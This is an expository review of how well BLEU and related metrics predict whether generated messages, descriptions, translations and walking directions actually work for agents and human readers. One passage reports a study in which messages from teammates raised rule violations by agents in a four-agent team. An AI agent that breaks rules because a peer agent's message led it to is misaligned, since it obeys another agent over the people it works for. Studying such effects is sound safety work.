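The two wrong instructions score twice as high against the pooled references as the clumsy one that works. Every bigram in "Move down three blocks" except "down three" matches one reference sentence or the other. "Up up up three" scores low, although the hand-coded interpreter would interpret it correctly because it is three word edits from the correct phrase and four from the wrong one.

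A score above that of random words therefore shows that the sender has learned which words the program uses and which of them go together, but not that it picks the right phrase for the square the receiver is on. Eloff and Engelbrecht used BLEU to measure the quality of the language and reported completion rates to show that the instructions worked. Random words are a sensible baseline for judging whether the messages resemble the program's English, but the comparison misleads a reader who takes "3.5 times" as evidence about communication.

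### Comparing with valid but irrelevant text

One remedy is to score each message only against instructions that are correct for the current position. As the table shows, this catches the error in "move down two blocks". But "up up up three", though correct, still scores below "move down three blocks", in which only one word of four, the direction, is wrong. Including every correct phrasing among the references would help with paraphrases, but not with instructions that are wrong in a single word.

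Another remedy is a stronger baseline made of valid instructions drawn at random. For example, a phrasebook might contain twelve sentences of the form "move [direction] [number] blocks", with four possible directions and the numbers two, three and four. A sender that ignores the maze and picks any of the twelve at random would score about 0.49 against the correct sentence, using pooled counts, while random words would score about 0.05. The gain from 0.05 to 0.49 reflects only knowledge of the phrasebook, so only a score above 0.49 is evidence that the sender took account of the maze.

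When references are pooled, as in the original experiment, the same baseline scores exactly 1.00, because every sentence in the phrasebook is a reference. A sender that picked its instructions at random from the phrasebook would have outscored the trained agents, which got 0.853.

Researchers who try to turn brain recordings into sentences face this problem too. Their systems combine a decoder for the signals with a language model that writes fluent text, so a system can produce plausible sentences while ignoring the recordings. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) uses two baselines. One picks words at random from the vocabulary, as in the maze game. The other gives the trained system random noise with the same scale and variance as real recordings, which tests whether the output depends on the input at all.

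*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) had already undermined much EEG-to-text research by reporting that models trained on random input scored about the same as models trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Much of the models' apparent skill came from the use of teacher forcing during evaluation, which raised scores at least threefold by supplying the correct previous words while the model predicted the next one.

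Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the test on eight models, replacing the EEG with noise in both training and testing. For the model BrainBART, BLEU computed on single words was 39.12 with real signals and 39.50 with noise in one test mode, and 13.75 and 14.18 in the other. Across all the models, they could not statistically distinguish the scores for signal and noise. They then recorded people imagining the same sentences repeatedly over several days, and replaced BLEU with the correlation between numerical representations of the signal and of the text. On the new data, BrainBART scored 14.92% with real signals and 5.96% with noise. Only the correlation depended on what the person was thinking, although a BLEU score of 39 looks better than a correlation of 15%.

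The random-phrase baseline also has a version for whole sentences. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes brain-to-text models that raise their scores with common words and stock openings such as "He was" and "The movie". Its test checks whether a generated sentence is closer in meaning to its own reference than to other sentences drawn at random from the data. Guessing succeeds half the time with two candidates and about 4% of the time with 24. Since all the candidates are real sentences from the same collection, a model gains nothing by writing in the right style.

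This test also has a weakness. When one older model was evaluated with teacher forcing, its output was matched to the correct reference out of two candidates 95.66% of the time, although it contained only 16.92% of the reference's content words. This was probably because teacher forcing had fed the model most of each correct sentence. Matching a text to its reference shows that the text contains the right information, but finding out where that information came from still requires changing the input.

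### Replacing the message before anyone receives it

For agents that act on messages, the most direct control is to replace the real message with a random one before the receiver gets it and check whether anything changes. This check is needed because messages can have no effect on the receiver, as with the game-playing agents of Lowe and colleagues.

In each round, the two agents exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. A table of payoffs, drawn afresh every round and visible to both, determined the rewards. To measure whether an agent's messages meant anything, Lowe and colleagues used speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

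SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) · p(m))]

The sum runs over all combinations of action and message. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) · p(m), so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. If two actions are equally common and the message always reveals the action, the sum is log 2, about 0.69. In games with two actions, the trained agents reached 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. One agent had clearly learned to signal its next action, so communication had emerged by the usual standards.

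The researchers then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before the other player received it. No message could influence anyone, yet speaker consistency was 0.198, compared with 0.202 for the normal agents. Average rewards were 1.42 and 1.43. Games with four and eight actions showed the same pattern.

Lowe and colleagues traced the pattern to how the agents were built. Each agent used one network for both its actions and its messages, with separate outputs only at the end. To choose well, the network had to group situations by the best action, and the message output used the same grouping. Messages correlated with actions even when the researchers never trained the message output. When actions and messages had separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, since a player could predict its opponent's action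 about as well from the payoff table alone.

Speaker consistency and BLEU are both calculated from the messages and something on the sender's side, either its actions or a set of reference sentences, so neither measures whether the receiver uses the messages. Comparing them with random messages on the same measure does not help, because Lowe and colleagues' agents beat random messages by a factor of about 200.

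*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) describes a similar, more recent experiment. The researchers trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a grid while sending each other a 0 or a 1 at every step. One agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% of the time after a 1. But when the researchers replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. They interpret this drop as confirmation that the agents use the messages, but a drop that small is weak support. The difference in moves could have arisen even if the agents ignored the messages, because both could see the whole grid and the same positions could have influenced one agent's message and the other's next move.

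### Two ways to measure what messages are worth

Experimenters can introduce random messages during training or after it, and the results mean different things. In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) used both methods in a navigation game that resembles the maze game, though their agents invented their own signals. The sender knows where the goal is on a 5-by-5 grid and sends one symbol. The receiver must find the goal from that symbol and its own position.

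The baseline was a receiver trained with a sender that emitted random symbols. This receiver does best by ignoring the symbols and searching every square. The baseline measures how much an agent can achieve without information, which is a lot in a small grid. The communicating agents did much better, close to the theoretical maximum and about as well as a single agent that knew the goal.

The random walker in Eloff and Engelbrecht's mazes is a similar baseline, and the chance correction also works for completion rates. It lowers the untuned pair's average from 0.82 to 0.45. On maze 5, it lowers the pair's rate from 0.68 to −0.39. That score is negative because the walker did better than the pair on that maze.

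Kajić and colleagues also took trained teams of five senders and one receiver, replaced one sender's symbol with a random one, and played 1,000 more games. Performance fell by between 28% and 88%, depending on the sender. In some teams with very large drops, one sender's symbol divided the grid into halves, so a random symbol could send the receiver to the wrong side. The result shows how heavily the receiver relied on each sender, but not how well a team would have performed if it had been trained with only four senders.

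Lowe and colleagues warn that silencing the channel after training might reduce success even if the messages never contained anything useful, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. To find out what communication adds, they recommend training one set of agents with communication and another without. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) did this in *s³* with teams of language models that search a tree of rooms for an exit, training some teams with the messaging tools disabled.

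They also compared their teams with agents trained to work alone. If one agent finds the exit 30% of the time, at least one of four independent agents will find it 76% of the time, so a team can look cooperative just because it has more agents. With equal training and computing budgets, the communicating teams beat independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

### Placebo messages between language models

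Almost any extra text can change a language model's answers, which complicates the test. Some of the changes will be improvements by luck, just as some random words match a reference. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured how large the gains from luck can be. One model sent another some background knowledge for a multiple-choice question, either as text or as a copy of its internal state. The researchers calculated how many questions the pair would get right if someone could always pick the better of the answers given with and without a message. A large gain on this measure is a common argument for using several agents.

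As a control, the researchers gave the second model either a message written for a different question or the same question with its answer options in a different order. Neither contained any information about the answer. After they matched the number of answers that changed, these inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the headline gain. Text messages still did significantly better than the control in five of seven combinations of models and questions, so some messages did help.

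Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used a similar control to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of merely receiving a message. Their models sent each other internal numerical states instead of words. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the messages raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 percentage points. Messages from other problems raised it by 8.33, which leaves 6.67 for the content (with a margin from 0.42 to 12.50). On simpler arithmetic problems, the messages lowered accuracy by one point overall, a small change that combined a 6.17-point loss from receiving a message from another problem with a 5.17-point gain from having the right content.

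In an added condition, the receiver generated its own message with a similar amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, this message worked at least as well as the other agent's. The message's content mattered on these problems, but the receiver didn't need another agent to supply it.

A wrong message can be much worse than none, so the choice of control can change the size of the result. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the proper message and 46.8% with a message from a different question. The researchers emphasise the 34-point difference between the proper and wrong messages, which is good evidence that the receiver uses the content. The benefit of communicating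 is the 8.2-point gain over no message.

The same distinction applies when messages do harm. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), an agent in a four-agent team received a teammate's message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format before acting. On tasks the agent could complete alone without breaking the rules, real messages raised rule violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and by 16.4 compared with the placebo. Most of the increase came from the messages' content, and about four points came from receiving any message.

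Gazzaev and colleagues also tried a more precise intervention on a simpler task, where the sender's message depended on a fact in a lookup table. They changed the fact but nothing on the receiver's side. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. Scrambling shows that a message matters, while a planned substitution also shows whether the receiver interprets it in line with the sender's information. The equivalent test in the maze game would replace "move up three blocks" with "move down three blocks" and check whether the receiver goes down three. It would also show how often the receiver adds moves of its own.

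## Descriptions that help a person pick out an object

Unlike the retrained maze receiver, which could learn its partner's habits, a person reading a description for the first time has only ordinary English to go on. Researchers can test a machine's writing on such a reader by showing several objects with the machine's description of one and asking the reader to click on it. They can then check whether the reader chose the right object and compare the machine's wording with people's descriptions of the same objects.

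Gatt and Belz (2008), in *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation judges the text itself, for example by its similarity to human writing or by readers' ratings. Extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect on something outside it, such as how quickly a reader finds the object. The two can disagree even when both are based on human readers. Gatt and Belz cite psychologists who found that unnecessary detail could slow people's search for an object, although people rated such descriptions no worse than brief ones.

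### Fifteen systems and two clicking experiments

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, used both kinds of evaluation on 15 systems from a 2007 competition. The competition used descriptions that people had typed for a target picture shown with six others, all pictures of furniture or people. For a small blue fan facing left, the human description was "the blue fan facing left".

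Each system received a list of every object's properties and chose which of the target's properties to mention. A simple program then turned the choice into words, always expressing a given property in the same words and position. The program did the same for the properties in the human descriptions, and its output became the reference texts.

Each experiment had 30 participants and 2,250 trials, or 150 per system. In the first, the description and the pictures appeared together, and Belz and Gatt recorded how long participants took to click a picture and how often they clicked the wrong one. In the second, participants read the description and then called up the pictures themselves, which separated reading time from identification time.

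In the second experiment, BLEU's correlation across the 15 systems was 0.39 with reading time, 0.04 with identification time and −0.08 with the error rate. None of these was statistically significant. If BLEU predicted usefulness, all three would be clearly negative, because better descriptions should mean less time and fewer errors. Among the other overlap metrics, only NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer n-grams, correlated significantly with a performance measure, and the correlation was in the wrong direction. People took longer to read descriptions from systems with higher NIST scores (0.54).

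| System | BLEU | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment | Reading time | Identification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.521 | 15.33% | 6.00% | 1.84 s | 2.19 s |
| DIT-DS | 0.457 | 10.67% | 2.00% | 1.30 s | 1.86 s |
| TITCH-RS+ | 0.303 | 6.67% | 1.33% | 1.28 s | 1.81 s |
| IS-FBS | 0.166 | (faulty version) | 7.33% | 1.46 s | 2.18 s |

IS-FBN had the highest BLEU score of all 15 systems. It also had the most errors in the first experiment and the longest reading and identification times in the second. TITCH-RS+ had a much lower BLEU score and the fewest errors in both experiments.

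IS-FBS had the lowest BLEU score and the most errors in the second experiment. Without it, the correlation between BLEU and errors, calculated from the published figures, changes from −0.08 to about 0.31. Belz and Gatt left the first experiment out of their correlations because IS-FBS had run with a bug. Among the other 14 systems in that experiment, higher BLEU scores went with more errors, with a correlation of 0.58, but this falls to 0.13 without IS-FBN. A single system can change the correlation a great deal, though none of these versions comes close to the strong negative correlation that a useful metric would have.

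### Different properties, same object

A description can pick out the target using properties that the human writer didn't choose. If the blue fan is the only small fan in the display, "the small fan" identifies it unambiguously. But that description shares no two-word sequence with the human writer's "the blue fan facing left", so its BLEU score is 0.

The same thing happens with a metric that ignores wording and compares only the chosen properties. Belz and Gatt also used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared properties divided by the total number in the two descriptions. "The small fan" mentions size and type, while the human description mentions colour, direction and type, so Dice is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4. BLEU and Dice scores had a correlation of 0.89 across the systems. Both measure whether a system mentions what one person happened to mention, though several other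 choices would also work.

Some habits in how people describe objects seem to help readers. The system IS-FBS always gave the shortest set of properties that identified the target. Gatt and Belz found that systems that produced more of these minimal descriptions had longer identification times (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest this may be because minimal descriptions often leave out the type of object, which people nearly always include even though it seldom distinguishes the target. They also suggest that some properties, such as size, require more mental effort from the reader. Overlap metrics don't distinguish habits that help readers from habits that make no difference.

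Systems that learned from the human descriptions produced descriptions more like them, with an average Dice score of 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the other systems. Average reading times were almost identical, at 1.371 and 1.376 seconds. People identified objects 0.08 seconds faster with the trained systems' descriptions, but the difference wasn't significant.

### How far the result holds

The contrast between IS-FBN and TITCH-RS+ is the weakest part of the evidence. In the second experiment, the test for differences in error rate gave a value of 13.88, and chance alone would give 14 on average with 15 systems. The systems' error rates were also not significantly correlated between the two experiments. IS-FBN's readers made 23 errors in 150 trials in the first experiment and 9 errors in the second, compared with 10 and 2 for TITCH-RS+, but these are two extremes picked from 15 systems. The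 systems' true error rates may not differ, and no metric can predict differences due to chance, so BLEU's correlation of −0.08 with errors is little evidence against it.

The times are better evidence. Systems differed significantly in both reading and identification time, and the results were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between the combined time in the first experiment and reading time in the second. BLEU therefore had differences to predict, but its correlation with identification time was only 0.04. With 15 systems, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.48 to 0.54, which makes a strong link unlikely but leaves room for a modest one.

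A second limit is that every system's description identified its target uniquely. Readers never saw an ambiguous or false description, which would be the most serious failure in ordinary use. The experiment therefore tests whether BLEU can rank adequate descriptions by how easy they are to use, but not whether it can tell adequate descriptions from inadequate ones.

The word converter also processed the human choices, so no system could lose BLEU points for using a synonym or a different word order. BLEU failed to predict performance even with this advantage. But the converter may have produced stilted phrases that slowed readers down and hid differences between the systems. The finding applies only to which properties a system mentions, not to how well it phrases them.

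### When some descriptions are wrong

Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, deliberately included bad descriptions. In their game, a listener sees three colours and picks the one the speaker describes. For 360 sets of colours, they collected 1,912 descriptions that fit only the target, 1,343 that also fit another colour, and 1,909 that fit a wrong colour. They measured how well different scores recovered this three-level ranking.

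Overlap with human descriptions correlated with the ranking, but less strongly than listeners' choices did. The correlation was 0.363 for BLEU on single words, the best-performing version of BLEU, and 0.482 for METEOR, which accepts synonyms. It was 0.701 for the choices of human listeners. Two simulated listeners reached 0.581 and 0.554, although each picked the right colour only about three-quarters of the time.

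The human listeners had an advantage, because Newman and colleagues had kept newly written descriptions in the top category only if at least two of three listeners picked the right colour. The researchers also point out that "blue dark on click the" would score as well as "click on the dark blue" in a listening test if both led to the right colour.

BLEU is a worse guide to task success when the systems differ greatly in how much they write. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, had eight vision-language models describe objects in 1,485 photographs. CogVLM had the highest BLEU score, 8.70 on the 100-point scale, but scored 26.67 in the human evaluation. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on BLEU and 59.80 in the human evaluation. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to be brief, its BLEU score rose to 5.78 and its human score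 fell to 51.72.

Across the eight models and two kinds of prompt, the rank correlation between BLEU and the human evaluation is about −0.64, calculated from the published figures, so machine-written descriptions with higher BLEU scores tended to do worse in the human evaluation. Length probably explains much of this. Most models wrote long descriptions by default, which lowers n-gram precision against short human phrases but gives the reader more information. People's spoken descriptions scored far higher than the models' on both measures, with 22.58 on BLEU and 92.20 in the human evaluation.

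Some researchers now leave word overlap out altogether. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) had 586 people listen to descriptions and click on the described object in a photograph. Three people heard each description, and it counted as a success if at least two clicked correctly. The experiment still included human descriptions, but as a standard of performance.

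| Speaker | Correct object | Words | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, untrained for the task | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.22 s |
| Trained on whether a simulated listener found the object | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.79 s |
| Trained on whether a simulated gaze ever reached the object | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.04 s |
| Trained on how far each word moved a simulated gaze towards the object | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.13 s |
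| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.87 s |

The simulated gaze came from a model that Wright and Suhr trained on recordings of people's eye movements. It predicted where a listener would look after each word, so the speaker could be rewarded for words that brought the listener's eyes closer to the target. The abstract reports that this cut descriptions from 15.4 to 4.0 words and raised success from 75.2% to 80.0%, but the two gains belong to different versions of the system. Success alone would favour the speaker that uses 18 words, but the length and time figures show the extra words and time it requires of the listener.

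### How rarely researchers have checked

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collects 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics research. Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood. Such a measure is a convenient way to judge a drug, but it is valid only if studies have shown that it predicts longer or better lives.

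Reiter borrowed a scale from medical research that counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low. BLEU produced mostly medium or high correlations only when it was used to compare whole translation systems. The correlations were poor for systems that generate other kinds of text, and for individual texts, even translated ones. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports BLEU as a quick diagnostic for people developing translation systems, but not as the main evidence that a system works.

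Even for translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was hard to predict. In the annual WMT competitions from 2007 to 2016, it ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English-to-German news translation, and from 0.12 to 0.90 for German-to-English. Although the task hardly changed over the decade, a high correlation one year did not guarantee a high one the next.

Belz and Gatt's paper was the only one of the 34 to compare systems' BLEU scores with task outcomes. Most of the others relied on people's opinions, as the original validation of BLEU did, and none measured the effect on people using a system in real life. The review is limited because Reiter searched only by title, in one archive, up to June 2017, but later papers that colleagues pointed out were consistent with its main findings.

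Cost is a likely reason for the gap. In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2016) note that very few papers in the preceding ten years had tested a text generator by its effect within a complete system, and suggest that such tests are too expensive to run for a single component. Reiter hoped that companies offering translation and similar services online would publish how BLEU scores relate to the results of their own user tests.

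### Translations that a program has to use

A cheaper alternative is to have a program act on the text instead of a person. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* to test whether the score for a single translation predicts the program's success at its task. In their example, a customer asks in Chinese whether there is any good Jamaican food in Cambridge. The translation reads "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", so the search program looks for restaurants in Jamaica.

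The researchers used three English-language programs. One turned questions about flights into database queries, one found the answer to a question in a passage, and one tracked what a customer wanted during a conversation. They gave each program machine translations of requests in other languages. They kept only the cases that the program handled correctly in the original English, so that they could attribute any failure to the translation.

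Nine metrics then had to predict the failures. For each metric, the researchers chose a threshold on a separate set of examples and treated any translation below it as bad. They compared these verdicts with what the programs did, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

MCC = (a·d − b·c) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of harmful and harmless translations the metric flags, and c and d are the numbers of harmful and harmless ones it doesn't flag. Suppose 20 of 100 translations cause a failure and the metric flags 20. Flagging at random would catch four of the harmful ones on average, and catching four gives an MCC of 0. Catching seven gives an MCC of 0.19.

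BLEU's values were 0.179 for the flight questions, 0.121 for the passages and 0.082 for the conversations. COMET-DA, which was trained on human ratings of translations, reached 0.228, 0.137 and 0.244. Moghe and colleagues class values below 0.3 as negligible. No metric passed 0.3 on any task, and neither did a vote among the three best. Such metrics agree more closely with human opinion when they evaluate whole systems, so these results fit Reiter's finding about individual texts.

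Their error analysis shows why. They examined translations in three languages that COMET-DA had rejected but the program had used without trouble. Depending on the task, between 49% and 73% of these contained no error, and most were correct paraphrases. COMET-DA also made the opposite mistake, giving a high score to a flight request that had lost the name of the airline. The best threshold also varied between languages. For the flight questions, the best BLEU threshold averaged 15.5 on the 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across languages.

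A program, though, can fail on wording that a person would understand. The flight program failed on "direct" where the original had "nonstop". Moghe and colleagues attributed 25% of the errors they examined on the flight task to the program itself, compared with 20% on the passage task and 5% on the conversation task. Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were therefore correct ratings of good translations.

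For part of the evaluation in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) translated 360 short texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian and had native speakers count the people mentioned. If a translation says that an architect discussed "her" day and then "his" career, readers count two people. Mohammed et al. scored the translations with COMET-QE, which needs no reference text, so the study tests a newer kind of metric rather than BLEU.

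The model EuroLLM had the highest average quality score in all three languages, but readers counted correctly for only 77% to 81% of its translations. Gemma 3 scored slightly lower, yet readers counted correctly for 87% to 89% of its translations. EuroLLM's lead in quality score was at most two points, but it was statistically significant in Arabic and Russian, so in those two languages the metric gave a higher average score to the translations that readers misunderstood more often.

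Mohammed and colleagues also had language models play a negotiation game, Welfare Diplomacy, with some messages passing through a translator. Some translators added a preface such as "here is the translation". These prefaces had a correlation of −0.93 with the quality score and 0.03 with failed or invalid moves. Translating "disarmament" as its opposite had a correlation of 0.08 with the score and 0.32 with failed or invalid moves. The researchers warn against treating these correlations, taken over 75 games, as evidence of causation, but they fit the earlier example of "left" and "right" in walking directions.

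### Asking raters whether an expression works

Some texts can't be tested by asking readers to click on the object described. For such texts, *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation* (Chen, Same and van Deemter, 2024) added questions about use to an ordinary rating experiment. It used short encyclopedia-style passages in which a system chooses how to mention each person, place or thing, for instance "AWH Engineering College" at first and "the school" later. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, readers' ratings had barely differed between the original texts and those produced by neural networks or a simple set of rules.

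In the new experiment, 128 native English speakers read versions from people and from four systems. Participants first judged whether an expression such as "the school" referred to AWH Engineering College, answering yes, maybe or no. They then rated the passage for clarity, grammar and coherence from 1 to 7, and suggested better wording for any expression they thought could be improved.

This time the human texts scored significantly higher than all four systems on every rating. On clarity they averaged 5.17, compared with 4.40 to 4.79 for the systems. The two neural networks' expressions succeeded about 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the human texts. On subjects unlike their training data, the networks' success rates fell to 66% and 71%. Chen and colleagues think the extra questions made participants pay closer attention. Ratings were also lower overall than in the earlier experiment,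 which fits that explanation, though the participants were different people.

Success and ratings still measured different things. The rule-based system had the highest success rate, 99.4%, because it mostly repeated full names, which the researchers counted as successful without asking participants. But its grammar rating was 4.12, compared with 4.85 for the human texts. Across individual passages, the number of "yes" answers explained only about 1% of the variation in clarity ratings, while the number of rewritten expressions explained about 8%.

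The question also made success easier, because it included the expression's intended meaning. A reader who had taken "the school" for a different institution could make the connection after seeing the name in the question. Asking "Which institution is the school?" would have tested whether readers could identify it from the text alone.

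## Walking directions followed by people

Unlike a reader who clicks on an object, someone following directions through a building makes a series of decisions, and one wrong word can make the later ones wrong too. The table gives the BLEU scores of three other versions of an example reference text, "exit the bedroom turn right then enter the bathroom", using runs of up to four words and the standard equal weights.

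| Version | Single words | Two-word runs | Three-word runs | Four-word runs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit the bedroom turn left then enter the bathroom | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.60 |
| exit the bathroom turn right then enter the bedroom | 9 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.59 |
| leave the bedroom go right and walk into the bathroom | 5 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

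In the first version, no run that contains "left" matches, which rules out one word, two two-word runs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs. The geometric mean of the shares of runs that match is still 0.60. The version that swaps the two rooms starts the walk where it should end, and it scores 0.59 even though every single word matches. The version that begins with "leave" is correct, but the longest runs it shares with the reference are "the bedroom" and "the bathroom", so it scores 0, or 0.13 with the smoothing method described earlier.

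An error of this kind lowers the BLEU score even less in longer directions. A 54-word text that matches its reference except for one wrong word in the middle scores about 0.95.

### A program that wrote directions as well as people did

*Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation* (Daniele, Bansal and Walter, 2016) evaluates both the wording of a program's directions and how well people could follow them. The program starts with a map of a virtual building and a route through it. It selects what to mention, including how many landmarks, using a policy learned from human directions. A neural network then turns the selected content into English. The human directions came from SAIL, a collection in which six people described 126 routes through three virtual buildings.

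On the test routes, single sentences had an average BLEU score of 72.18 out of 100, the figure in the paper's abstract. With counts pooled over the whole test set, as BLEU's designers intended, the score was 45.39.

Daniele and colleagues then recruited 42 people online to walk through the virtual buildings using a keyboard. The walkers made 227 attempts with human directions and 214 with the program's, across 50 routes. With the program's directions, they reached the exact destination 4% more often and ended far from it 6% less often. Successful walks were also 9.52 seconds shorter on average, but this difference was not significant. In a survey after each walk, 72% rated the program's directions easy or very easy to follow, compared with 52% for the human ones.

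With samples of this size, a four-point gap in arrivals is about one standard error, which suggests that the program did about as well as people. That is a good result, but it is little evidence about BLEU, because with only one program there was no ranking to check. The researchers also computed BLEU on different texts from the ones people followed. For BLEU, they gave the network a formal summary extracted from the human directions, so it already had the human writer's choice of landmarks and only had to find the words. The directions that people followed came from the complete program, which had chosen its own landmarks.

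The references were also flawed. SAIL contains mistakes such as "left" for "right", and the researchers left them in. On one route, none of the five people who followed the human directions arrived, while all five who followed the program's did. On another, the human directions mentioned "fish walled areas", which could have described most of the nearby hallways, and none of the five people who followed them arrived. A program that copied the human directions for these two routes would get a perfect BLEU score of 1, even though they failed to guide anyone to the destination. Daniele and colleagues warned that BLEU gives low scores to correct instructions worded differently from the references, which is why they ran the walking experiment.

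### Nearly 12,000 walks

A much larger trial, reported in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), tested several sources of directions. It used Room-to-Room (R2R), a collection of routes through photographed interiors of real buildings, with three sets of reference directions for each route. The trial focused on two neural networks, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, which turn a sequence of panoramic photographs into directions. Other researchers had widely used both networks to produce extra training data for navigation programs, but had not asked people to follow the networks' directions.

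Walkers saw the building in first person and moved from one photographed viewpoint to the next. Three people followed each set of directions, and 37 people made 11,886 attempts. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues collected new directions from human writers and damaged copies of them in three ways. They swapped direction words (left for right, inside for outside), swapped the objects and rooms mentioned, or removed, repeated or reordered whole phrases.

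They also built Crafty, a program that fills in templates. It scores objects by how unusual they are, converts the route into movements, and picks landmarks with a statistical model that favours nearby objects and tends to stay with the same one for several steps. Its output reads like "curve left. you should see a tv ahead of you." Crafty has an advantage over the networks because it uses human labels of the objects in each building, while the networks have only the photographs.

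The table shows the results for 340 routes. BLEU and SPICE are on a 100-point scale, and walkers rated the directions from 1 (far too many mistakes to follow) to 5 (no mistakes).

| Directions | Words | Reached the goal | Rating | BLEU | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54.1 | 75.1% | 4.25 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| Human, phrases rearranged | 52.0 | 62.6% | 3.85 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Human, direction words swapped | 54.8 | 58.9% | 3.67 | 8.2 | 19.4 |
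| Human, objects swapped | 55.1 | 51.3% | 3.33 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 22.3 | 47.7% | 3.83 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| Crafty (templates) | 71.2 | 43.6% | 3.48 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Speaker-Follower | 24.7 | 42.3% | 3.64 | 23.3 | 18.7 |

People did better with deliberately damaged human directions than with either network's directions. Speaker-Follower was no better than the templates, and EnvDrop was only slightly better. On another 783 routes, in buildings that weren't in the networks' training data, success fell to 35.8% for Speaker-Follower and 42.3% for EnvDrop. Nobody walked without directions, so the trial doesn't show how many of these arrivals were due to luck or sensible exploration, as with the random walker in the maze game.

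BLEU gave almost the opposite result. EnvDrop's score was about two and a half times that of the human directions, though people following its directions failed twice as often. Swapping direction words in the human directions lowered their success rate by 16 percentage points but their BLEU score by only 1.7 points. Rearranging the phrases lowered success by 12.5 percentage points and BLEU by 0.1 points.

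Style explains much of this. The networks learned from R2R's directions, which are short (about 26 words on average in a later trial), and wrote directions of similar length. The new human writers used twice as many words and had never tried to match the older writers' style. Their directions, like the object descriptions in the 2008 experiment, could work without resembling the references.

### Where BLEU ranked the directions correctly

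Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between metrics and walkers with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of two things on one scale with their order on another:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel out. The seven sources in the table and the two networks' results on the 783 further routes make nine sets of directions, or 36 pairs. Besides success, the researchers used SPL, a measure of path efficiency that gives an arrival full credit only if the walker took the shortest route, and less credit the longer the detour.

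Based on the published averages, BLEU puts 18 of the 36 pairs in the same order as path efficiency and 18 in the opposite order, so its τ is 0. SPICE, which ignores word sequences, agrees with path efficiency on 29 pairs and disagrees on 7, so its τ is 0.61. Zhao and colleagues resampled their data to estimate 90% intervals for τ. For path efficiency, the interval was −0.22 to 0.00 for BLEU and 0.44 to 0.78 for SPICE. For success, it was −0.22 to 0.39 for BLEU and −0.06 to 0.61 for SPICE. Both success intervals include zero, though SPICE's only just does, so both are compatible with no relationship. METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr did no better than BLEU.

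Sixteen of BLEU's 18 errors come from comparing a network's directions with a human-written or damaged set. In all 16 such comparisons, it gives the higher score to the network's directions, which people followed less efficiently. It correctly orders all six pairs among the four sets written by the networks, five of the six pairs among the human directions and their three damaged versions, and seven of the eight pairs involving Crafty. The numbers are small and some differences in score are tiny, but the pattern fits the advice of Callison-Burch and colleagues to use BLEU only for comparing systems that work in similar ways.

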